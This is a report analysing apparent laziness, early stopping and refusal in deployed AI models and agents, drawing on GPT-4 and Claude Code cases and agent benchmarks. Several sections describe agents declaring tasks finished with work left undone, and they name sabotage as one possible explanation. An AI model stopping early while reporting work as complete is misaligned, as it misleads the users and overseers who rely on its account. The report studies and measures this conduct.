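# Can AI systems become indifferent or disengaged? Low effort, refusal and withdrawal in deployed models

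## What disengagement could mean in an AI model

AI models sometimes do less work than a task needs, and users often describe this as laziness, boredom or a loss of interest. Suppose a company asks an AI system to check 200 invoices against their purchase orders. The system opens 60, finds a few errors, writes a summary and stops. It still had access to the other 140 files, it had time and money left, and invoice 61 was no harder than invoice 60. The company would like to know why the system stopped, and whether it could have been bored in a literal sense.

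### The parts of the system

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, which are billions of numbers, turn the input into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, that training sets the weights and that they are read-only by the time customers send requests. A user can steer the model by adding documents or instructions to the input, but this does not change the weights.

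In reinforcement learning, which is one part of training, the model attempts tasks and a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, including its instructions and the session so far. Every invoice the system opens adds to that text, and a long job can fill the window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes compaction in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The model summarises the message history, keeping unresolved bugs and design decisions and dropping redundant material, then continues from the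 summary and the five files it accessed most recently. A summary can drop something whose importance only shows later. If the summary of the first 60 invoices recorded the errors but left out the 140 files still waiting, the model would continue from a text in which the job looked finished.

The invoice system is an agent, which Anthropic defines as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and acts with little or no human oversight. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the harness as every fixed part of the agent other than the weights. A limit of 500 tool calls, for example, is part of the harness.

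Many services also have an effort setting. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, which affect everything the model produces, including its reasoning, replies and tool use. The model receives the level as an input alongside the request, and training has shaped how it responds. The level doesn't set a hard limit, but it can still make a large difference. Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts, its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check or stop early at the low level. An agent that leaves invoices unopened may therefore be running on a low effort setting that somebody chose to save money.

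### Four senses of "over time"

When people complain that a model has become lazier over time, they may mean over an afternoon or over a year, and what has physically changed differs from case to case.

Within one session, the text in a model's context window changes but its weights do not. Longer text can make the model perform worse. Anthropic reports that recall of information from the window declines as the window fills, more gently in some models than in others. It attributes this to the model relating every token to every other, which makes *n*² pairs in a text of *n* tokens, and to training material including fewer long sequences than short ones. The decline is far from uniform, though. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave older models twelve facts to remember and then up to 200 turns of conversation,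 each padded with hundreds of words of distracting text. The models retained the facts much better than the researchers expected. But remembering a project's codename is easier than keeping track of 140 unchecked invoices, so the result is little evidence of how models handle long tasks.

By default, an AI model starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Anything that carries over is stored text, such as a memory file, a to-do list or a note left for the next session. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, an experiment published in February 2026, had agents summarise documents, and a manager rejected adequate work from half of them five or six times without explanation. Those agents then expressed slightly less faith in the legitimacy of the system they worked in. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for their successors, and successors who read notes from the repetitive work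 showed the same shift although their own work was light. The researchers surveyed the agents' political attitudes and did not measure how much work they did. But the follow-up shows how a change in one session can reach later ones, through a file that somebody can open, edit or delete.

A provider may change what runs under the same product name by substituting another set of weights, rewriting the harness or changing a default. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort unless the developer chooses another level, while Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so Anthropic notes that a request that omits the setting runs one level lower on the newer model. To someone who has just upgraded, this could look like a loss of interest, but the old model has not changed and the customer is now using a different one.

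Further training changes the model's weights, sometimes with side effects that surprise its developers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6 percent of a set of prime numbers in March and 2.4 percent in June. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor suggested that the model may never have been testing for primes, and that extra training had merely changed its usual answer from "yes" to "no". If so, the score fell without any loss of ability or effort. Customers receive the retrained model as a new version, so these two kinds of change are easy to confuse. Some companies are also building models that keep learning while in use. Doing a task could alter such a model's weights, which would make a session harder to distinguish from a round of training.

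Most deployed models have fixed weights, which rules out fatigue in the human sense. Exertion changes a worker's body and rest restores it, but neither work nor a pause changes the model's weights. The model uses the same weights for the two-hundredth invoice as for the first, and a fresh copy given the same text and settings would compute essentially the same probabilities. Pausing overnight would not help, because the accumulated text would still be there, though starting a new session would clear it. Anthropic does describe an "attention budget" that each new token depletes, but the strain on that budget depends on the length of the text, whether it came from ten hours of work or one large file. An agent could still do less work because of a crowded context window, a discouraging note, a lower default effort setting or another round of training.

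### A definition by behaviour

In this report, "disengaged" and "indifferent" describe a model's behavior. A model is disengaged when its effort falls even though its ability, instructions and resources haven't changed. It is indifferent when its effort tends to stay low in this way across many kinds of task, no matter what depends on the result.

The conditions exclude many cases. If invoice 61 is a scan that the model cannot read, the agent lacks ability. If the company asked for a sample or set effort to low, the agent is following instructions. If the harness cut the run off at its spending limit, the agent ran out of resources. Hallie suggests a rougher version of this test, in which users ask whether the model "did not know enough" or "did not try hard enough". If the model had everything it needed, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, the user probably needs a more capable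 model. A skipped file or a test that was never run suggests too little effort.

Showing that a model could have done more requires a comparison. Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a 1,000-word analysis and got 326 words. When they added an instruction to be exhaustive and slightly increased the randomness in its choice of words, the same model wrote 988. This shows that the model could write more, but not that its effort had fallen from some earlier level, because the two runs had different instructions. Length can also mislead. When asked to explain eight problems, the model covered only five in its plain answer, yet that answer was longer than the "detailed" one, at 299 words against 269.

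### What the behaviour looks like in the records

Four behaviours tend to get lumped together as disengagement. They leave different traces.

| Behaviour | In the invoice case | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort: doing markedly less than the task needs | The agent opens all 200 files but compares only the totals | Tokens produced, tool calls, files read, checks run |
| Early stopping: ending the task with required work undone and allowance left | The agent opens 60 files and ends its run | Share of subtasks done, unused allowance, the recorded reason for the ending |
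| Refusal: openly declining all or part of a request | The agent replies that it will not check the invoices | The wording of the reply |
| Bail: leaving when the harness offers a way out | The agent uses an exit tool and the session closes | The log of exits and the text just before each one |

Token and tool-call counts are the easiest figures to collect, but they are also the easiest to misread. In Hallie's example, a debugging plan lists three hypotheses, and if the first check finds the bug, it makes sense to skip the other two. A low count is evidence of low effort only when compared with some measure of what the task required.

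For early stopping, researchers can supply that measure by building tasks with known parts. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built business workflows of increasing size, confirmed with a scripted run that each could be completed, and used that run to set a limit on tool calls. They then recorded the share of goals each agent met and the share of its tool calls it had left. Among failed runs on the largest tasks that ended with a submitted answer, 54.0 percent met less than a quarter of their goals and still had more than half their tool calls left. Both measurements are needed because an agent that met few goals may have run out of calls, and one with many calls left may have finished the task.

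To judge whether an agent stopped early, researchers also need to know whether the agent or a limit ended the run. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can package their abilities into cheap, reusable programs, agents had a tool for declaring the task complete. In 21 of 60 runs, the agent hit the spending limit before using the tool, so it did not stop early, even if its results were thin. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, often declared completion near the start. When the logs do not record why a run ended, researchers have to infer the reason. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had full records for one set of research-engineering runs and found that the agent itself ended 66 percent of them. For a second, public set, they knew only that most runs finished before the deadline, so they took a graded submission near the end as a sign that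 the agent had handed in its work.

Refusals are at least visible to the person asking. A model can refuse a request and continue the conversation, or leave the conversation ("bail") without having refused anything. The number of recorded bails also depends on whether the harness gives the model an exit tool. Without one, the count will be zero, even if the model might have used it.

### Rival explanations, and the words "lazy" and "bored"

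Suppose the records confirm that the invoice agent stopped at 60 by its own action, with plenty of allowance left. Three explanations remain.

- **Ordinary failure:** the agent lost track of the remaining files, or could not manage a job of that length.
- **A learned habit of economising:** training rewarded cheap or brief work, so the weights now favour stopping once a result looks good enough.
- **Sabotage:** the agent left the files unchecked in order to bring about some other outcome, such as letting a false invoice through.

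One explanation is that the model has a habit of economising. In the Fortune article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that companies train models to solve problems without using too much compute, "for obvious economic reasons", and that this can conflict with what users ask for. The 60 opened files are compatible with all three explanations, so telling them apart requires experiments that vary one condition at a time.

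Because "lazy" fits the output in each case, it explains little. Users were already calling ChatGPT lazy in 2023. "Bored" also suggests a state behind the output, and models readily generate reports of such states. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues asked five older models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Programming tasks scored high and counting to a billion scored low. The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the question. They also correlated with another model's scores for effort, at 0.31 to 0.44, which leaves most of the variation in effort unexplained.

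The same researchers lowered effort by telling models that a task was meaningless, or that there was "no point in trying hard". The second statement comes close to an instruction to do less, so the resulting drop in effort falls outside the definition of disengagement given above. Nahum and colleagues also caution that a motivation score does not imply any inner experience. Human writing is full of complaints about tedious work, and a model trained on it could learn to give counting to a billion a low score and a short answer, whether or not it felt anything. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* similarly suggests that its agents may have taken on the character of people who do the kind of work they were given.

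## When the service changes and the model seems to try less

If the invoice agent opened all 200 files last month and opens only 60 today, the company should first check whether the provider has changed something. Customers tend to notice the effect well before they learn the cause.

### The "lazy" GPT-4 of 2023

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 was leaving answers incomplete, especially when they asked for code. The model would write part of a program and put a comment where the rest should have been. OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints on 8 December, but said it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional".

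Some users took this to mean that the model was changing by itself. OpenAI denied this in a follow-up post, which Search Engine Roundtable quoted. It said that differences between models can be subtle and affect only some prompts, so customers and staff may take a long time to notice them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, the company added that two training runs on the same data can produce models with different personalities and writing styles. The timing fits this explanation, because OpenAI had released a new version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November, and users could have spent the following weeks noticing how it differed.

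Another guess was that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. This could happen without an update to the model's weights, because a date in its instructions changes the input. Rob Lynch, a product manager, tested the idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with a date in December. Simon Willison, a programmer who reposted the result on his blog, gives the average lengths as 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. Chance would very rarely produce such a gap (p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷). But the December answers were only 5 percent shorter, Lynch used a single task, and he didn't check whether the programs were complete. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result. Even if the effect was real, it was too small to explain programs with whole sections missing.

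Others suspected that OpenAI was cutting costs. In Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, Louise Matsakis pointed out that shorter answers save the company money. That gives OpenAI a motive to shorten them, but doesn't show that it did so.

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI announced an updated GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to reduce "laziness" (*New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). Soon afterwards its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024). The makers of Aider, a programming tool, had collected 89 tasks in which GPT-4 Turbo had to reorganise Python code and was prone to leave some of it out. They reported in *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* that the new version did worse on these tasks than the November model.

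Aider's makers had already reduced the problem without changing the model. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that lazy coding fell to about a third of its previous level when they changed the format in which the model submitted its edits. If a new format can remove most of the problem, an unlucky change of format could also cause it.

### What changed between March and June 2023

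Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) had documented large changes in GPT-4 earlier that year. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* compared the March and June versions of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first version of the paper reported the collapse in prime-number scores described above.

Every number in that first test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that when they tried 500 composite numbers, the March model called almost all of them prime too. This supports Kapoor's suggestion that only the model's usual answer had changed. In the revised paper, half of the 1,000 numbers are composite, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. Part of that drop may come from easy questions, because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random and more than half were even. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number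 with a factor below 30.

The drop in GPT-4's coding score came largely from a change in format. The share of its programs that ran as submitted fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June, because the June model wrapped its code in punctuation that formats it in a chat window but stops it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70 percent of the June programs passed, so the code itself had improved since March.

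One result does look like reduced effort. The researchers asked GPT-4 to count "happy numbers", which reach 1 if you keep adding up the squares of their digits, and told it to think step by step. Its average answer shrank from 2,163 characters in March to 10 in June, and its accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent. The steps had mattered, since the March model scored only 27.0 percent without that instruction. But GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also retrained, wrote longer answers and scored higher in June.

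### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post that follows the case, credits Ben Vanik with the data analysis. Vanik's report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), covers 234,760 tool calls, mostly from work on a compiler, a program that translates code for a processor. Vanik compared a good period with a bad one:

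| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Changes made by rewriting a whole file | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik also tried to measure how much the model reasoned before acting. Claude Code began hiding the reasoning text in early March, but each block of reasoning still carried a coded signature, whose length correlated with that of the text (0.971 across 7,146 blocks that showed both). Based on the signatures, the median block's estimated length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

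Finally, Vanik wrote a script that searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?" and made the agent carry on if it found one. It made the agent carry on 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before then.

The zero in the last figure may only mean that nobody was checking for these phrases yet, because Vanik added each one to the script after an incident. The script also can't tell an excuse from a true statement, and some of the problems that the agent called an "existing bug" may really have been existing bugs. Claude itself wrote the report, and its totals don't always match. The interventions add up to 149 by category but 176 by date.

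The comparison between periods has problems too. Vanik had lost most of the January logs, so the good period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the bad one. The work had also changed. In February Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time, but by early March often ran ten or more, across ten projects. The largest weekly fall in files read per edit, from 21.8 to 6.3, came at the start of February, before any change that Anthropic later acknowledged, so the ratio evidently depends a good deal on the type of work. Still, the measures all moved as one would expect if the agent were putting in less effort, and other users were making similar complaints.

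Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, but he named two other changes that could have reduced the reasoning itself. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 9 February, used "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason, instead of a fixed budget. In early March, the default effort setting went from high to medium.

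The February change fits Vanik's data better, because estimated reasoning had already fallen by two-thirds before March. But Vanik's baseline for reasoning ended on 8 February, the day before Opus 4.6 came out, so the audit may be comparing two different models.

In another reply, Cherny discussed five transcripts from a user whose sessions were all set to high effort. The model had invented facts, such as a version number, in turns where it did no reasoning, but answered correctly in turns where it reasoned at length. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns. This is the closest the Claude Code affair comes to disengagement as defined above, because effort was set to high and the model had the resources to reason but sometimes didn't.

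### Anthropic's explanation

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The model's weights stayed the same throughout (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026).

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. The company announced the change in a pop-up message, but users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it at medium. After more complaints, the company reversed the change on 7 April.

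According to Hallie, the effort setting influences how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. Vanik measured similar habits. An agent on medium effort could therefore read less and ask "should I continue?" more often because of the setting, and a user who had missed the pop-up would not know why. One commenter under Cherny's reply had missed it and estimated that they lost about a day of work to the poor output.

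**Lost reasoning, 26 March to 10 April.** Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also store recently used text to make follow-up requests cheaper, but they drop it after a period of inactivity, so resuming an old session costs more. To reduce that cost, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour.

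A bug made the software clear the agent's record of its reasoning again on every later turn. As the agent kept working with less and less of that record, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, partly because it affected only sessions that had sat idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

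Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so on 16 April Anthropic added a line to its system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every session. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic could remove this pressure to be brief by deleting a sentence, whereas similar pressure during training would have changed the model's weights.

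The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but many customers had already lost patience, and some told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

The explanation doesn't account for all of the audit's findings. Vanik's data end on 1 April, before the word limit was introduced, so the limit cannot have caused anything in them, although Nolan mentions it as a cause of the laziness that Laurenzo described. The bug could have affected only the last week of the data. Lower default effort could explain some of the March decline, but the decline began in February. That earlier decline could have come from the new model, the change in Vanik's own work, or adaptive thinking, which Anthropic's post doesn't discuss. The published data aren't enough to tell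 which.

### Requests that go to a weaker model

Sometimes a different model answers the request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8, while developers who used the API, the interface for sending requests from their own programs, got a refusal unless they had switched on this fallback. In both cases Fable 5 never received the request, so the refusals developers got did not come from that model.

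Anthropic at first hid the intervention for requests about cutting-edge AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would give weaker answers to these requests without telling users, which Anthropic disclosed on one of the 319 pages of the document accompanying the release. To a user, this would have looked just like a capable model not trying. AI researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic announced that it would also send these requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user each time.

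The fallback made Fable 5 hard to test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that Opus 4.8 stepped in on about 8 percent of its tasks. Anthropic had reported under 5 percent of sessions, but the two figures are compatible because the tests contained many science questions and ordinary use probably contains fewer. Vals AI, another evaluator, scored Fable 5 both with the fallback and with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall score only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, which moved it from second place to 94th.

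On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over some or all of the work, but these were different tasks and may have been harder. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested.

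Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, describes a more visible system. The app displays a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it, but the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a document the user never opened can trigger the change. If an agent were checking invoices for a drug company, one of the files could trigger a switch to a weaker model for the rest of the job. Someone who overlooked the notice might think the agent had lost interest halfway through. Anthropic now also applies a narrower version of the fallback to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

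### How a customer can detect a change

Users often suspect a change they can't prove. A blog post in Japanese, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* (roughly, "Testing whether Claude Opus 4.8 was weakened"), describes one developer's impression that output sometimes got worse from mid-June 2026 and later recovered. The developer found too little evidence that Anthropic had swapped the weights, but listed many other things that can change under the same model name, including the system prompt, the effort setting, the fallback rules and the version of Claude Code.

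The easiest precaution is to pin the model by requesting a specific dated version. OpenAI's January 2024 update came as a dated version, but the company also introduced a general name that would switch customers to later versions automatically, CIO Dive reported. Providers eventually retire old versions, however, and in 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept them for only a few months. Pinning also wouldn't have protected users from Anthropic's three changes, which were all outside the weights. Claude Code users can compare their installed version of the program with Anthropic's published *Changelog*.

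It also helps to set the effort level explicitly, so that a new default has no effect, and to log the settings for every run. Cherny could rule out the effort setting for those five transcripts only because Anthropic had a record of it. A useful log would include the date, the model requested, the model that answered, the effort level, the harness version and the reason the run ended. The reason needs some detail because, according to Anthropic's developer guide, its API returns the same "refusal" code whether a classifier blocked the request or the model declined it. A second field identifies the classifier.

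A customer can run the same set of tasks every week or month to check whether the results have changed. Aider's 89 tasks worked well for this, producing results that contradicted OpenAI's announcement. The tasks should resemble the real work, including its awkward parts. For example, a set of short, fresh sessions would have missed Anthropic's caching bug, which appeared only after an hour of inactivity. The customer should also score content separately from format, because a change in format could again make improved code look much worse.

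Chance can also make two versions look different, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions, and 2.8 percent of the March version's answers changed between runs, compared with 7.0 percent of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27 percent changed, far too many to put down to chance. Smaller differences are harder to judge. In Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), a report on a programming benchmark, Opus 4.8 scores 45.3 percent and Opus 4.7 scores 41.3, but each score has a margin of more than six points either way, so the older model could be just as good.

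A standard formula gives the number of runs needed before and after a suspected change:

n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *p* is the usual success rate and *d* is the drop the customer wants to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real drop. If the agent normally succeeds half the time, about 100 runs on each side are enough to detect a drop of 20 percentage points. Detecting a drop of three points takes about 4,400 runs on each side. Repeating the same tasks on both sides reduces these numbers somewhat, but few customers could detect a change as small as the one Anthropic found from its word limit.

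When a drop shows up, the customer can look for the cause by restoring one condition at a time: the old model version, the old effort level, a fresh session, or an earlier release of the harness. If the invoice agent opens all 200 files again at high effort, the default effort setting probably caused the drop. If none of these changes restores the old behaviour, the customer has to look at the task and at how the model handles a job of that length.

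## Stopping before a long task is finished

An agent works in a loop. On each turn, the model writes either a request to use a tool or a message that the job is done. After a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and gives the model another turn. A "done" message ends the run, whether or not the work is complete, unless the developers have built a check into the harness. Without such a check, if the invoice agent has the results of 60 files in its context window and a closing summary is the most likely next output, the run ends with 140 files unopened.

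A run can also end because the agent hits a limit on time, money or tool calls. The unused allowance, meaning the share of the limit left when the agent stopped, shows whether it ran out or gave up. Suppose the company allows 500 tool calls. If the agent used all 500 on 60 invoices, it ran out, and a larger allowance might have let it finish. If it gave up after 150 calls, raising the limit to 1,000 would probably change nothing.

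### Agents that leave near the start

Liu and colleagues ran five models on 1,050 business tasks of increasing size. They measured size by the amount of text that passed between a scripted solution and its tools, which ranged from about 64,000 tokens or fewer in the smallest group to as many as a million in the largest. A documentation project, for example, grew from 6–10 pages to 52–105. The allowance for each task came from the script:

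B = R + A/2

Here *R* is the number of tool calls the script made, and *A* is the number of those calls that carried out business operations. The limit was comfortable, since successful runs typically used about 10 percent more calls than the script. An agent that stopped with over half its allowed calls left had made at most three-quarters as many calls as the script.

The models were told their budget, and the instructions explained that a final answer would end the whole task, even if it was unfinished. After a first final answer, the harness asked the agent whether it was sure, and the run ended only if the agent gave a second one. Few of these endings can therefore be formatting errors.

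The agents failed in 2,826 of the 5,250 runs. In 2,558 of those failures they handed in a final answer, and in only 169 had they used up their allowance of calls. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash met an average of 92.3 percent of its goals on the smallest tasks and 21.3 percent on the largest. Among the failed runs that it handed in, the median unused allowance rose from 18.1 percent on the smallest tasks to 96.1 percent on the largest. The median run in that largest group had met 1.2 percent of its goals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed a milder version of the same pattern, and its median unused allowance rose from 8.7 to 53.9 percent.

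An agent that stops after 4 percent of its calls has done hardly any work, so something near the start of the run must be enough to make it stop. One obvious difference from a small task is the longer to-do list.

A long list doesn't make every agent stop early, though. xAI's Grok 4.6 met 73.4 percent of its goals on the largest tasks. In one successful run it arranged 256 bookings over 3,571 tool calls, working through 170 errors. When a piece of work failed a check on the largest tasks, agents across the five models later got it to pass in 74.1 percent of cases on average, and left only 10.1 percent without another check. If they had generally lost interest, they would presumably have given up on more of these failures.

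### The context window and "context anxiety"

In one of the largest documentation tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had 81 pages to complete. It submitted a final answer after finishing 11 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. When the harness prompted it to confirm that it was sure, the model submitted another final answer without doing any more work.

The harness compacted sessions only when the text reached an estimated 200,000 tokens, and it had not yet compacted this one. The original instructions and results were still in the context window word for word, so a summary that left out the other 70 pages cannot explain this run. A bad summary might still explain why the invoice agent forgot 140 files.

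Compaction does cause some problems. Liu and colleagues found that steps relying on an earlier result passed their first check 77.2 percent of the time when compaction had removed that result, and 84.5 percent when it was still in the context window. Retries closed most of the gap but required more checking. Agents whose sessions had been through compaction met 71.3 percent of their goals, compared with 37.0 percent for comparable runs without it. This doesn't show that compaction helps, because an agent that quits early never gets far enough to need it.

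Some developers suspect that models stop early because they expect to run out of room in their context window. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, called this "context anxiety" in September 2025, after rebuilding Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model seemed to track how full its context window was. When it judged that the window was nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even if plenty of room remained. Cognition avoided the problem by giving the model a window of a million tokens and using only 200,000 of them. Anthropic later described the same tendency in Sonnet 4.5 and reported that it was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5.

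Under Cognition's workaround, the model could still use only 200,000 tokens, which suggests that the apparent limit mattered more than the real one. A model could learn from its training data that text tends to conclude near a limit, so the behaviour needn't involve anxiety.

Context anxiety explains the earliest exits less well. A model that stops after 4 percent of its calls is unlikely to be near the end of its context window. It might still predict from a list of 81 pages that the work won't fit, but then the size of the task would be prompting the exit, not a nearly full window. Researchers could test this by keeping the task the same and varying only the window size they tell the model it has.

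### The same model in another harness

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the finance tasks in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, with the same medium reasoning setting and tool-call allowances. It completed 42 of them, compared with 9 of the same 50 tasks in the original harness, and the number of failed final answers fell from 38 to 8.

The model's weights hadn't changed, so most of those failures can't have come from a fixed inability to do the tasks. It is harder to say what made the difference, because the experiment changed several things at once. Codex let the model call the business tools directly, used its own method of compaction and reached the model by a different route.

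The choice of finance tasks also limits the result. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol met between 85.8 and 93.7 percent of its individual goals in finance, depending on the size of the task, but it usually failed the requirements for the whole job. Codex may mainly have helped it meet the few goals that remained. The documentation run that ended after 11 pages failed differently, and nobody reran the documentation tasks in Codex. A customer whose invoice agent stops early still has good reason to try another harness before blaming the model, because switching takes little effort and could help a lot.

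### Agents that don't find the next step

An agent may also stop because it can't work out what to do next. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases built from the records of real patient advocates, who help people get medical care and deal with insurers. In one case, a patient needs a new walker, and the agent has to find out which insurance plan pays, get a prescription and place the order. The agent starts with only a short description and a few contacts, and can take up to 150 actions.

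Fourteen models attempted each case three times, and 1,053 of the 1,974 runs missed at least one required outcome. In 744 of these, the agent called the "finish" tool before the work was done, often while reporting the case as complete. Only 219 runs reached the action limit. The agents had usually started the work, since just 3 percent of the early finishes contained no operations.

Forgetting is an unlikely cause because, after every action, the harness put an updated file in the model's instructions listing the facts, contacts and documents the agent had found and the number of actions it had left. Vasudevan and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly stop because they don't find the route to the outcome. To test this, they gave two models a complete route known to work. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent for Gemini 3.7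 Flash and from 44.0 to 97.2 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

Both models could do the work once they knew the steps. If they had stopped early only because they couldn't find those steps, that would count as a failure of ability rather than disengagement. Setbacks don't seem to have made them stop early either, because neither model's pass rate improved when Vasudevan and colleagues removed the delays, deadlines and misleading contacts from the cases.

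However, the agents never saw the list of required outcomes, so a verified route gave them a checklist of what was left to do as well as directions. Giving agents the outcomes without the route would show how much of the improvement came from each. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed to find the route, but it also stopped searching while it could have made more calls and asked more people. It averaged only 46 steps per case, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the action limit.

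With less reasoning, Gemini's pass rate fell to 10.6 percent and Muse Spark's to 17.0 percent, which fits the idea that planning is the hard part. But the share of Muse Spark's runs that reached every outcome fell by only 8.5 points. Most of the drop in its pass rate came from breaking rules, such as sharing a patient's details without permission, rather than from leaving cases unfinished.

### Running out of time

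Far fewer agents end their own runs when the time limit is tight. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as repairing a climate-data program and reproducing published experiments. The time limit was 90 minutes, and most of the failed runs timed out while the agent was still working.

| Study | Limit | Failed runs analysed | Ended by the agent | Ended by the limit |
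|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, business workflows | Tool calls, set from a scripted solution | 2,826 | 2,558 (91%) | 169 (6%) |
| Vasudevan and colleagues, patient advocacy | 150 actions | 1,053 | 744 (71%) | 219 (21%) |
| Li and colleagues, terminal tasks | 90 minutes | 660 | 124 (19%) | 518 (78%) |

The studies used different models and tasks, so the percentages don't measure a single tendency to give up. They also depend heavily on how long the agents were allowed to run. A run that times out after 90 minutes can't show whether the agent would have quit after 100. A company that allows its invoice agent very little time will see few early exits whether or not the agent is persistent.

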